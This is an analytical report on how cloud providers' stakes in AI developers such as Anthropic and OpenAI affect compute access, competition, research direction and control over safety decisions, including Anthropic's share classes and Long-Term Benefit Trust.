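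No published evidence shows a provider turning a developer away to protect its investment. The startups lost out because they could not commit to long contracts, and a customer the size of OpenAI would have crowded them out even if Microsoft had owned none of it. Some of the partners' discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, but staff could not compare them with the discounts other big customers had negotiated privately. Staff also did not know whether startups were still short of computing capacity by the time of the report.

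The risk that a computing provider with a stake in one AI developer will refuse to serve a competitor grows when capacity is tight and shrinks as new data centers open. A hypothetical provider owns 15% of a developer, and a competing developer asks for $100 million of computing, on which the provider would earn $40 million. Refusing is profitable only if it raises the first developer's profits by more than $267 million, which is a lot to expect from one lost contract. In a shortage, though, the provider can sell the same capacity to another customer, so refusing costs it almost nothing and even a small stake could be reason enough to refuse.

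The European Commission has argued that minority stakes between suppliers and customers may raise worse concerns about cutting off rivals than full mergers do, according to the economics consultancy NERA (2022). That argument fits best when a customer gains influence over its supplier, because the customer then bears only part of the loss from the supplier's forgone sales. In the cloud deals, the supplier holds the stake in the customer. If Amazon refused to sell computing to Anthropic's rivals, it would bear the whole loss and receive only its share of Anthropic's gain, so it has less reason to refuse than if it owned all of Anthropic.

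Recent deals also weaken the concern. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and still agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity. Anthropic has two big cloud providers as shareholders, but the shortage still forced it to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at high prices. Anthropic nonetheless warned investors that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute," according to Reuters.

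### The cost of leaving a supplier

Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses make it expensive for an AI developer to leave its cloud provider. FTC staff suspected that developers accept longer commitments than they otherwise would because the commitments are bundled with investment and computing capacity. The staff could not tell whether developers could have obtained both without the other terms.

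Technical barriers also make it harder to switch clouds. Engineers write some of a model's software for a particular type of chip. Amazon's software kit for its Trainium chips works only with Amazon's chips, which only Amazon's cloud offers, so a developer that leaves may have to change its cloud and its chips at once. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later.

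Large developers have since dealt with this by adding suppliers instead of switching. OpenAI, which once had to use Microsoft exclusively, now has contracts with Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras. Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* repeats the company's statement that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. (That tells us where customers can buy Claude. Amazon was still Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.)

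A developer that adds suppliers is still bound by its contracts with the earlier ones. Anthropic's non-cancelable commitments totaled $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, and by November 2026 it owed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone. It has more choice about which supplier to use as it grows, but less freedom to cut back. Smaller developers benefit less from this strategy, because few can afford the engineers to make one model run well on several kinds of chip.

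Staff also worried that smaller cloud companies could not win the customers they need to grow if AI developers must buy cloud services from their investors. This concern looks less serious than it did in 2024. CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda all have very large contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, though Nscale's depends on money it has not yet raised.

### What an investor learns about a competitor

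Investors' access to revenue figures, model output and technical staff matters for competition because all three cloud providers in the FTC's study also build their own models. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Another wrote that it could learn the "art" of refining models sooner by working with its partner than by waiting for its own models to mature. One company described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

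If that happened often, a developer would have less reason to spend money on new methods, since its investor could use them too. Microsoft is the best case to check because it had the broadest license. Six years after first investing in OpenAI, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Caproasia. Microsoft would have had little need for a second outside developer if it had managed to copy OpenAI's work, although it may have wanted to spread its risk or win another cloud customer. Training methods also age quickly, so what an engineer learned from a partner in 2023 was probably worth much less by 2026.

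The three providers can get some of this information without owning shares in the developers. Each sells its own models alongside other developers' models in the same catalog. At least one tracked how often customers chose its own models over others' and used the figures in its business decisions. Microsoft's catalog held nearly 1,700 models in 2024, most of them from companies that were not part of any such partnership. If Amazon had to sell its Anthropic shares, it could still see how much its customers use Claude.

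The FTC's study does not cover a newer risk. In 2024, each of the three cloud providers had a partnership with only one of the two developers, but Amazon and Microsoft now deal with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each can therefore learn how much computing capacity both developers plan to buy, and roughly when. Amazon or Microsoft could use its knowledge of how badly a developer needs capacity when bargaining with it, or engineers who work with both developers could accidentally pass one's plans to the other. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

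### Owning part of a competitor

Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so if it improves Gemini and takes customers from Claude, it loses about 14 cents for each dollar of profit that Anthropic loses. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that stakes like this have dampened competition among the big technology companies and that US enforcers should make the companies unwind them.

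*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) provided the standard way to estimate the size of the effect. It builds on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of the companies in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000.

The reasoning starts from a simple model in which companies sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. A company with a larger market share gains more by holding back output to keep the price up, so its profit margin is proportional to its share, s. Suppose company i also owns a fraction β of company j, with no say in how j is run. Company i now cares about β of j's profit as well, and it behaves as if its market share were sᵢ + β × sⱼ. Averaging the margins of all the companies, weighted by their shares, gives the ordinary HHI plus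 one extra term:

**Rise in the index = β × sᵢ × sⱼ**

Salop and O'Brien call this case a silent financial interest. A full merger of the two companies raises the index by 2 × sᵢ × sⱼ. The table uses hypothetical market shares of 30% for Google and 25% for Anthropic, along with Google's actual stake in Anthropic.

| Case | Calculation | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Google owns 13.7% and has no influence | 0.137 × 30 × 25 | 103 |
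| Google and Anthropic merge | 2 × 30 × 25 | 1,500 |
| Google owns 13.7% and fully controls Anthropic | (0.137 + 1/0.137) × 30 × 25 | 5,577 |

The last row follows from the same model, though it may look like a mistake. An owner with 13.7% of the profit and all of the control would run Anthropic for Gemini's benefit, because it would keep everything Gemini gained and bear only 13.7% of what Anthropic lost. Nobody has suggested that Google has such control, since its shares carry no general vote. But the row shows that the limits on votes matter far more for competition than the limits on ownership. The assumption of no influence fits Microsoft less well than Google. Court documents that Sharma describes show Satya Nadella and other Microsoft executives giving their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board in November 2023.

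The 103-point rise is just above the threshold in the 2023 US merger guidelines, which presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market already above 1,800. But that threshold is meant for mergers, and the size of the rise depends on the invented market shares. If Google and Anthropic each had 20% of the market, the rise would be 55 points.

Amazon has a larger claim on Anthropic's profits than Google does, at 23.8% counting its unconverted notes. But if Amazon's own models had 5% of the market and Anthropic's had 25%, Amazon's stake would raise the modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that accounts for partial ownership, by only about 30 points.

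Even these numbers are uncertain because the model simplifies competition in AI. Developers' products differ, and they compete at least as much by releasing better AI models as on price. Some run at a loss to grow faster. The model also leaves out the money Google earns by renting computing to Anthropic and the cut it keeps when it sells Claude to its cloud customers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so its suppliers were then earning more from its customers through such payments than through any share of its profit. Google would still have the incentive these payments create if it sold its shares.

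Google's stake in Anthropic is also small relative to the rest of its business. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put the stake at 3.6% to 4% of Alphabet's market value in mid-November 2026. At those prices, a 1% fall in Alphabet's shares would have cost its shareholders as much as a 25% to 28% fall in Anthropic's. Google regards AI as a threat to its search business, so it is unlikely to hold Gemini back to protect a 13.7% stake in a competitor.

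Economists have argued about this family of measures for a decade. In 2015 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used Salop and O'Brien's framework to argue that large funds' holdings in several airlines at once had pushed up fares. *Common Ownership, Institutional Investors, and Antitrust* (2018) describes how that work and related studies rely on the modified index. Critics reply that the index is calculated partly from market shares, which partly depend on prices, so a link between the index and prices does not show which caused which. Later studies of airlines and banks have had mixed results.

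It is harder to decide how much influence to assign each shareholder. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a set of slides from the New York State Bar Association, treats the theory as settled and control as poorly measured. O'Brien himself wrote about the "mis-applications" of common-ownership research in Competition Policy International's *Common Ownership Revisited* (2019).

Much of that dispute doesn't apply to Google's stake. A fund that holds shares in several airlines has to persuade each airline's managers to compete less aggressively with the others, and nobody is sure how it would do that. Google's managers control Gemini directly, so they don't have to persuade anyone. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but any estimate of its size is a guess.

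### Investors with stakes in several developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own shares in more than one leading developer.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, probably less since | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025, plus shares bought alongside the listing | None known |
| Amazon | Up to about 5.9% | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | None known |
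| Nvidia | About 3.5% | $20 billion in two installments | Shares in its owner, SpaceX, worth $19.7 billion in September 2026 |

Google may belong in the table as well, because it bought shares in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX took over xAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI also share financial investors. Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, partly because founders did not want to share plans with an investor who also advised a rival. Asianet Newsable lists Sequoia, Coatue, Dragoneer and Altimeter among the funds that have put $2 billion or more into Anthropic, and all four have also invested in OpenAI. Any such list is incomplete because Anthropic's prospectus identifies holders of less than 5% only if they were selling. Amazon and Google are the only large shareholders it names.

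Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic add nothing to Salop and O'Brien's index if Nvidia has no influence over either company, because neither company's managers then have any reason to care about the other's profits. The stakes would matter if Nvidia could sway both. Even then, Nvidia might not want the two to compete less, because it sells more chips when developers race to train bigger models.

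Amazon and Microsoft differ because they sell their own models. Each now loses something when its models take customers from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger, so it accounts for most of the effect.

### A map of the whole supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to measure how concentrated the industry's relationships are beyond a few famous deals. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, started with 36 model developers and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022, collecting more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They ran each document through a language model twice to record who was connected to whom and how, for example as investor, supplier or partner.

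After duplicate names were merged and organizations that appeared fewer than three times were dropped, the dataset had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links. A manual check of 50 randomly chosen records confirmed 45 in full. Four could not be checked because the source was no longer available, and one had the wrong status.

The concentration analysis includes only established links between companies and uses each company's share of the links as its market share. The last column below gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same HHI, so a lower number means more concentration.

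| Links | Companies | Held by the best-connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |

Computing is the most concentrated part, which fits the FTC's first concern, and investment is the least concentrated by the measure in the last column. The study counts links and ignores their size, so it is misleading to compare its figures with the usual scale in competition law. The computing links score about 540 on that scale, well below any level that would worry an authority, but a press release about a small trial counts as much as Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting the links by revenue would show more concentration.

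The method also biases the results in the opposite direction, toward companies that the researchers searched for. All 15 of the best-connected organizations, led by Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the 36 names on the search list. A company that was not on the list, such as Oracle, enters the data only through documents about someone else. The study also counts a link again in each month that a document mentions it, which favors companies with constant press coverage. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have a link in all 48 months. The ranking is therefore partly a result of the search list, though a fairer search would probably still place Google and Nvidia among the best-connected organizations.

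Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join, but not all their measures support this. Inequality among companies and the top tenth's share of links have both gradually risen. The effective number of companies (the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration) has also risen, which points to less concentration. All three can rise when hundreds of companies with few links join, because the newcomers make the network more unequal without making the leaders more dominant. The study is better evidence that a few companies are central to the industry than that their dominance is growing.

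It also examines how separate the rival camps are. An algorithm that groups organizations by shared connections put OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and US federal agencies. But about 55% of all links were between organizations in different groups.

The data also include indirect ownership that would not appear on a list of shareholders. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 was a founding partner of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that invested in OpenAI. Oracle invested in Cohere and also rents computing capacity to it, a smaller version of Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic.

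### The competitors that corporate money created

Google entered this market with its own chips, data centers and a highly profitable business to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of these, but became two of its strongest competitors, largely with money and computing hardware from other large companies. Google and Amazon helped fund Anthropic's growth, and this did not protect their own models from competition. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion a year later, according to NDTV Profit, and some of those customers would otherwise have bought Gemini or one of Amazon's models.

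Sharma quotes emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that suggest why Microsoft invested. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough" from OpenAI. He still supported investing, and wrote that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS", meaning leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. Sharma rightly reads this as Microsoft protecting its cloud business. Competition among cloud providers also led Microsoft to fund a new developer that its own leaders doubted. If a single provider had dominated the cloud market, OpenAI could not have threatened to leave, and it might have received much less money.

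An investment can also remove a competitor if the investor relies on its partner and stops building its own models. Executives at one of the three providers in the FTC study were inclined to do this. The inclination doesn't seem to have lasted, since all three now sell their own models alongside their partners'.

The fate of less successful developers supports the defenders of corporate investment. In 2024 the heads of three AI startups went to work for the big cloud providers: Inflection's joined Microsoft, Adept's joined Amazon, and Character.ai's returned to Google. FTC staff cited these moves when they asked whether AI talent was becoming concentrated in a few companies. A developer that stays independent with Amazon as a 14.7% shareholder competes harder than one whose leaders have become Amazon employees. But corporate investment does not guarantee independence, since Microsoft had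 invested in Inflection in 2023.

The case for corporate investment in AI startups is strongest for the years up to about 2023, when no one else was offering a young developer billions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips. By 2026 Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars in one public listing and rent computing power from half a dozen suppliers. The early investments probably did create competition, but that doesn't justify every term that came with them, and some of those terms run into the 2030s.

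### Developers without a big cloud behind them

Mistral and Cohere are examples of AI startups without a major shareholder like Amazon or Google. Mistral's lead investor in 2025 was ASML, a Dutch maker of chip manufacturing equipment, which took about 11% but has no computing capacity to rent out. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to pay for a data center. Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google have both invested, was worth over $1 trillion at its offer price, roughly 40 times Mistral's latest valuation or the one Cohere was seeking.

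Investment from cloud companies can't explain all of that gap. American developers also had far more venture capital available and a larger home market of companies willing to pay for software, and Anthropic is two years older than Mistral. Mistral and Cohere also rely on large suppliers for computing, since Microsoft provides some of Mistral's and Oracle provides Cohere's. The comparison suggests that a developer can survive without a major cloud shareholder, but neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close to challenging Google.

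The best counterexample is China's DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own chips. Developers around the world use its models, though no cloud provider was among its founders. It ranks 14th among suppliers in Cen and colleagues' data, just behind Cohere, even though the search covered mainly English-language sources and probably undercounts Chinese suppliers.

Most of the other leading Chinese companies in that data, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei, already own large data centers and develop models in-house. One owner therefore controls both the developer and the cloud, which is more concentrated than Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic. An American ban on cloud companies' stakes in developers could push the industry the same way if the cloud companies spent the money on their own models instead.

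## Effects on what AI startups research

An owner such as Alibaba can tell its in-house researchers what to work on. A minority investor usually can't, but it can still change what a startup studies by providing data, chips or customers, because researchers tend to work on problems for which they have these.

### How research can shift without a vote

Corporate investors influence a startup's research most directly through joint projects. If a startup with 40 researchers assigns eight of them to a product for its investor, a fifth of its research staff now work on a problem the investor helped choose, even if the investor owns only 2% of the shares. NTT's joint research with Sakana AI on models that use less power suits NTT, which has big electricity bills. But Sakana AI may have wanted to study this anyway, and NTT may have invested for that reason. Nearly all the evidence on this subject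 leaves the same doubt about whether the investment changed the research.

Access to an investor's data can influence what a startup researches, even if the investor doesn't request any particular work. A startup that gains access to a telecom operator's call records will probably build something that uses them, because its competitors can't.

Cheap chips from an investor can change what a startup researches. Suppose a team has $10 million for experiments, and one training run costs $1 million on its investor's chips and $2 million on anyone else's. The team can afford ten runs on the investor's chips but only five on others, so it will mostly use the investor's. Methods that run badly on those chips will look worse than they are, and after a few years the team will know a lot about the methods that suit the chips and little about the rest.

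Customers also influence research. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the big cloud providers, and the businesses that buy this way want models that write code and handle documents reliably. Their demand probably affects Anthropic's priorities more than any shareholder request, though Anthropic would want these customers whoever owned its shares.

Hiring makes these shifts last, because a startup that recruits specialists in its investor's chips or industry then has employees who will propose more work in those areas.

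Secrecy terms can limit what outsiders learn from a startup's research. An engineer who sees plans for an unreleased chip normally has to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and a paper explaining why a training method works well on that chip might reveal its design. The startup may therefore leave out the details or publish nothing. Outsiders don't know how often this happens.

### What patent studies found

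Economists usually measure a startup's research by its patents. In *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014) compared startups with at least one corporate investor to startups backed only by independent venture capital firms, across most industries. Balachandran (2018) made a similar comparison in the US life sciences in *Pipes or Shackles?*. *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, an OECD working paper by Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026), has the largest and most recent sample of the three.

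| Study | Startups | Result for startups with corporate money |
|---|---|---|
| Chemmanur and colleagues, listed companies | 2,129 that went public between 1980 and 2004, 462 of them with corporate money | 26.9% more patents in the three years before listing, 44.9% more in the four years from listing |
| Chemmanur and colleagues, all startups | Venture-backed startups, listed or not, in the five years after their first funding | About 7.5% more patents in the fifth year |
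| Balachandran | 217 with corporate money and 568 similar ones without | About 30% fewer novel patents and 58% more drugs entering trials over five years |
| Berger and colleagues | More than 44,000 worldwide, with 240 corporate investors | Fewer patents, but more citations to them |

Chemmanur and colleagues suggest two reasons why corporate investment might help startups innovate. A corporate parent often understands the startup's technology, and startups in an industry close to the parent's patented more. Corporate investors also funded struggling startups for longer before giving up. Their funds don't have the ten-year life of an ordinary venture fund, and most of their managers earn a salary and bonus instead of a share of the profits, so a slow project hurts their pay less.

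But the benefit was concentrated in pharmaceuticals, medical instruments and chemicals, and in computers, communications and electrical equipment. In software and internet services, the category closest to most AI startups, corporate money made no visible difference to patents.

### Did investors change the research or pick it?

A startup with a corporate investor may patent more because the investor helped it, or because the investor chose a startup that would have patented a lot anyway. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* shows that the choice is far from random. Companies tend to start investing in startups after their own innovation has declined. They pick startups that work on similar technology but know things the companies don't, and they tend to stop investing once their own innovation recovers.

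Chemmanur and colleagues tried in two ways to separate corporate investors' influence on companies from their choice of which companies to fund. They first matched each company that had corporate money with companies of similar size, profitability, research spending and industry that did not. The companies with corporate money still had roughly 25% to 40% more patents before listing and 38% to 60% more after, but the two groups' patents received about the same number of citations after listing. Private startups don't publish accounts, however, so the researchers could match companies only on their figures in the year of listing. By then the investors had been involved for years and might already have changed those figures.

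The second test followed startups from their first funding round. Those with and without corporate money patented at similar rates at first, but a gap of about 7.5% had opened by the fifth year. Among startups that later went public, the gap was about 5%. Both are far smaller than the 27% and 45% in the first comparison.

Chemmanur and colleagues think influence is the more likely explanation, though they say they cannot rule out choice. The second test suggests that choice explains more of the large gap than they think. But that test may also understate influence, because it counts a startup as corporate-backed only if a corporation joined its first round. A startup that first took corporate money in its third round is in the comparison group.

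Balachandran instead used investors' budgets to estimate the effect of investment separately from investors' choice of startups. A corporate fund usually gets its money year by year and tries to keep supporting the startups it has already invested in. If many of them need money in the same year, the fund has less left for new ones, however good they are. He again found fewer novel patents and more drugs in trials.

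A novel patent here is one that combines technical categories no earlier patent had combined. The average startup in the sample filed about 0.8 of these in five years and put 0.5 drugs into trials, so a 30% drop is a fraction of a patent per startup. Still, the two results make sense together, because a drug company knows how to turn a discovery into a product and is wary of strange ideas. One founder said "stick to your knitting" was the attitude of an investor that had opposed a new direction.

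The effect also depended on which of the investor's employees the startup was likely to meet. The drop in novel patents was nearly three times as large for startups in the same city as the investor's headquarters, and it roughly disappeared for those near one of its research sites. Balachandran uses location as a proxy for contact with executives or scientists, which is reasonable but indirect. If the pattern holds in AI, engineers who share chip designs are less likely to narrow a startup's research than executives who ask about next year's products.

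Unlike Chemmanur and colleagues, the OECD study found a drop in the number of patents, which was largest when the investor came from a highly digital industry. The OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026), which summarizes the research, offers two explanations. Startups may adapt their work to the investor's products at the expense of more independent ideas, or investors may now care more about financial returns and back fewer, bigger inventions. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the drop is large enough to worry about.

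Citations also rose for patents that startups had filed before the corporation invested, and an investor can't have influenced research that was already finished. The OECD concludes that corporate money makes a startup's existing technology more visible. The rise in citations therefore partly reflects more attention rather than better research.

A fall in patents may not mean a fall in research. A patent application makes the invention public, and a software or AI startup may prefer to keep a method secret, especially once a large investor's lawyers are advising it.

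None of these studies isolates AI startups. *The Role of Digital Platforms in Shaping Tech Venture Innovation* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) comes closer to the cloud deals because it examines the largest digital platforms' investments, alliances and exchanges of staff with startups, but it covers technology ventures in general. The trade publication Global Venturing suspects that the OECD's concern comes mostly from the giant AI deals, which are nothing like the work of most corporate investors. If so, most of the evidence doesn't address that concern, because it comes from ordinary corporate investors. This evidence is a weak basis for predicting how Amazon affects Anthropic.

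### Startups that fear copying

Startups also choose their investors, and some refuse corporate money because they expect the investor to copy them. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) studied 1,646 young ventures that raised money in the 1990s. In industries with weak legal protection for inventions, a startup was less likely to take money from a corporation whose products it would compete with. The pattern reversed in industries with strong protection.

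The startups most exposed to copying often never sign a deal with a corporate investor, so the samples in the patent studies leave out some of the worst outcomes.

Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, in *Swimming with Sharks*, looked at how startups protect themselves. They followed 701 US technology ventures through their funding rounds from 1979 to 2003, and found that 55% took corporate money at least once. They estimated how much each factor raised the probability of a corporate investor joining a round, for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in that factor:

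| Factor | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| The startup needs more money | 10% |
| Its industry needs expensive manufacturing | 4% |
| The startup is in a later funding round | 4% |
| Trade secrets protect inventions well in its industry | 2% |
| Patents protect inventions well in its industry | No significant effect |

Waiting to take corporate money helps a startup because a finished product and a settled plan make it harder to copy or pressure. One venture capitalist warned that a startup that takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". The fear has some basis, since a corporate investor told researchers that its stakes had given it a say in product development.

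A corporate investor can also benefit from the research of a startup that fails. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) found that parent companies were more likely to cite the patents of failed startups they had backed if the patents covered technology new to them, and that they then explored related areas. Citing these patents is legitimate and may preserve useful work that would otherwise be lost.

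Model developers do not fit this research well. OpenAI and Anthropic took money early from companies that build competing models, even though patents protect little in their field. The strongest factor Katila and colleagues found, the need for money, probably explains why, since a developer that needed billions of dollars and thousands of chips could not wait for a safer investor.

### Amazon's chips and SK Telecom's call centers

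Amazon's Trainium chip is the clearest case of an investor's hardware shaping a model developer's technical work. When Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic said its engineers were writing code that controls the chip directly and contributing to Amazon's software for it. Those engineers could have spent the time on Nvidia's chips, which most of the industry used.

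It is harder to say how much of this came from Amazon's shareholding, because Amazon was also Anthropic's main supplier of computing, and a developer short of capacity has good reason to learn to use whatever chips it can get. Using several kinds of chip made Anthropic's engineering less dependent on any one supplier but added work, since its models have to run well on all of them. No public evidence shows that Trainium changed which kinds of model Anthropic trained or which scientific questions it studied.

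SK Telecom's investment had much less effect. Anthropic made the telecom version of Claude by adapting a general model it had already finished, so the investor's needs changed one version of the product but, as far as outsiders can see, not Anthropic's main research.

SK Telecom's lack of influence is unsurprising because its stake was tiny. Google is a stronger test of whether investors shape research, since it is a much larger shareholder and has a competing model. Anthropic has spent billions of dollars training general-purpose models that compete with Gemini, which it probably would not have done if Google's product interests had set its research agenda. Google may still have had smaller effects, because outsiders can't see the projects Anthropic considered and dropped.

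### What company labs publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses published papers, which are a better measure of AI research than patents. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public research database. OpenAlex listed no Anthropic papers, so the team gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's from the companies' websites.

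"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then used an OpenAI model to check whether each match was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies in the study wrote 1,527 of the generative AI papers and the universities wrote 3,578.

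The companies' papers were cited far more often, averaging 78 citations each against 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. The sample missed an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead was larger than these figures show.

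The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes uses and risks of AI products already on the market, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright. Both are shares of all generative AI papers, including work on making training faster, not just safety papers. The team identified papers on these topics by keyword. Its medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could easily miss a paper on diagnosing patients.

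The companies wrote 24 papers on accuracy, almost as many as the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as much overall. The companies wrote only 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while the universities wrote 53 on each. Commercial motives could explain the difference, because businesses that buy AI models complain about wrong answers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on the public. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the difference to a focus on catastrophic future risks, but their data cannot separate the two causes.

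The study measures what company labs publish and does not test the effect of outside investors. Testing that effect would require comparing a developer's papers before and after a corporation invested, or comparing developers with and without corporate investors. Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote about 88% of the companies' papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about 8%, so the 4% figure mostly describes the in-house labs of two large corporations.

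## Who can overrule a safety decision

An investor cares when a developer's next model goes on sale, though it may not care which problems the developer's researchers study. Suppose a developer finishes a model, finds in testing that it could help people break into computer networks, and holds it back. An investor that has planned products and data centers around that model will want it released. Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic that could force a release, and Microsoft has none at OpenAI. Directors, trustees, founders and, at Anthropic, the staff have that power.

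### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public prospectus, divides its shares into five classes, only two of which carry a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
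| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders cast their 50.1% through Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote in it, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share.

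The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Financial Express lists their holdings at about 1.7 billion Class A shares in total, some of which are options or awards they don't yet own outright. That is at most about 13% of the shares that existed after the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with less than 3% of the shares but the same 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote.

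If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shareholders. When all seven founders vote yes or no, there is always a majority, so this rule matters mainly if a founder abstains or leaves. Amazon would gain nothing from a deadlock, because its Class N shares don't count in the split.

A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The draft the newspaper described also counted the founders' successors, which could keep the share in existence after the founders are gone.

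### What the trust can and can't do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Four seats were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

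The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself and would have to elect directors who would dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

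Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops assumes this warning gives the trust time to stop the action through its directors. The trustees would probably hear beforehand if Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model's weights to an investor, but an ordinary release to customers doesn't obviously count as a transfer.

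The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October. So was a separate voting agreement that may bind the trust in how it picks directors, though loops could not tell whether it does. This is a serious gap for a body meant to protect the public, because outsiders cannot check how secure the trustees' one real power, picking directors, is.

### How founders and employees can override the trust

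Until the listing, the known threat to the trust was that a supermajority of shareholders could rewrite its rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this power as a safeguard in case the design proved faulty. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might use it, but Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, replied that they couldn't because they owned no voting shares. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but identified the investors' supermajority as a weak point.

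The prospectus added an override by insiders. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity, so an early engineer who pledged a large holding has far more votes than a recent recruit who has pledged nothing.

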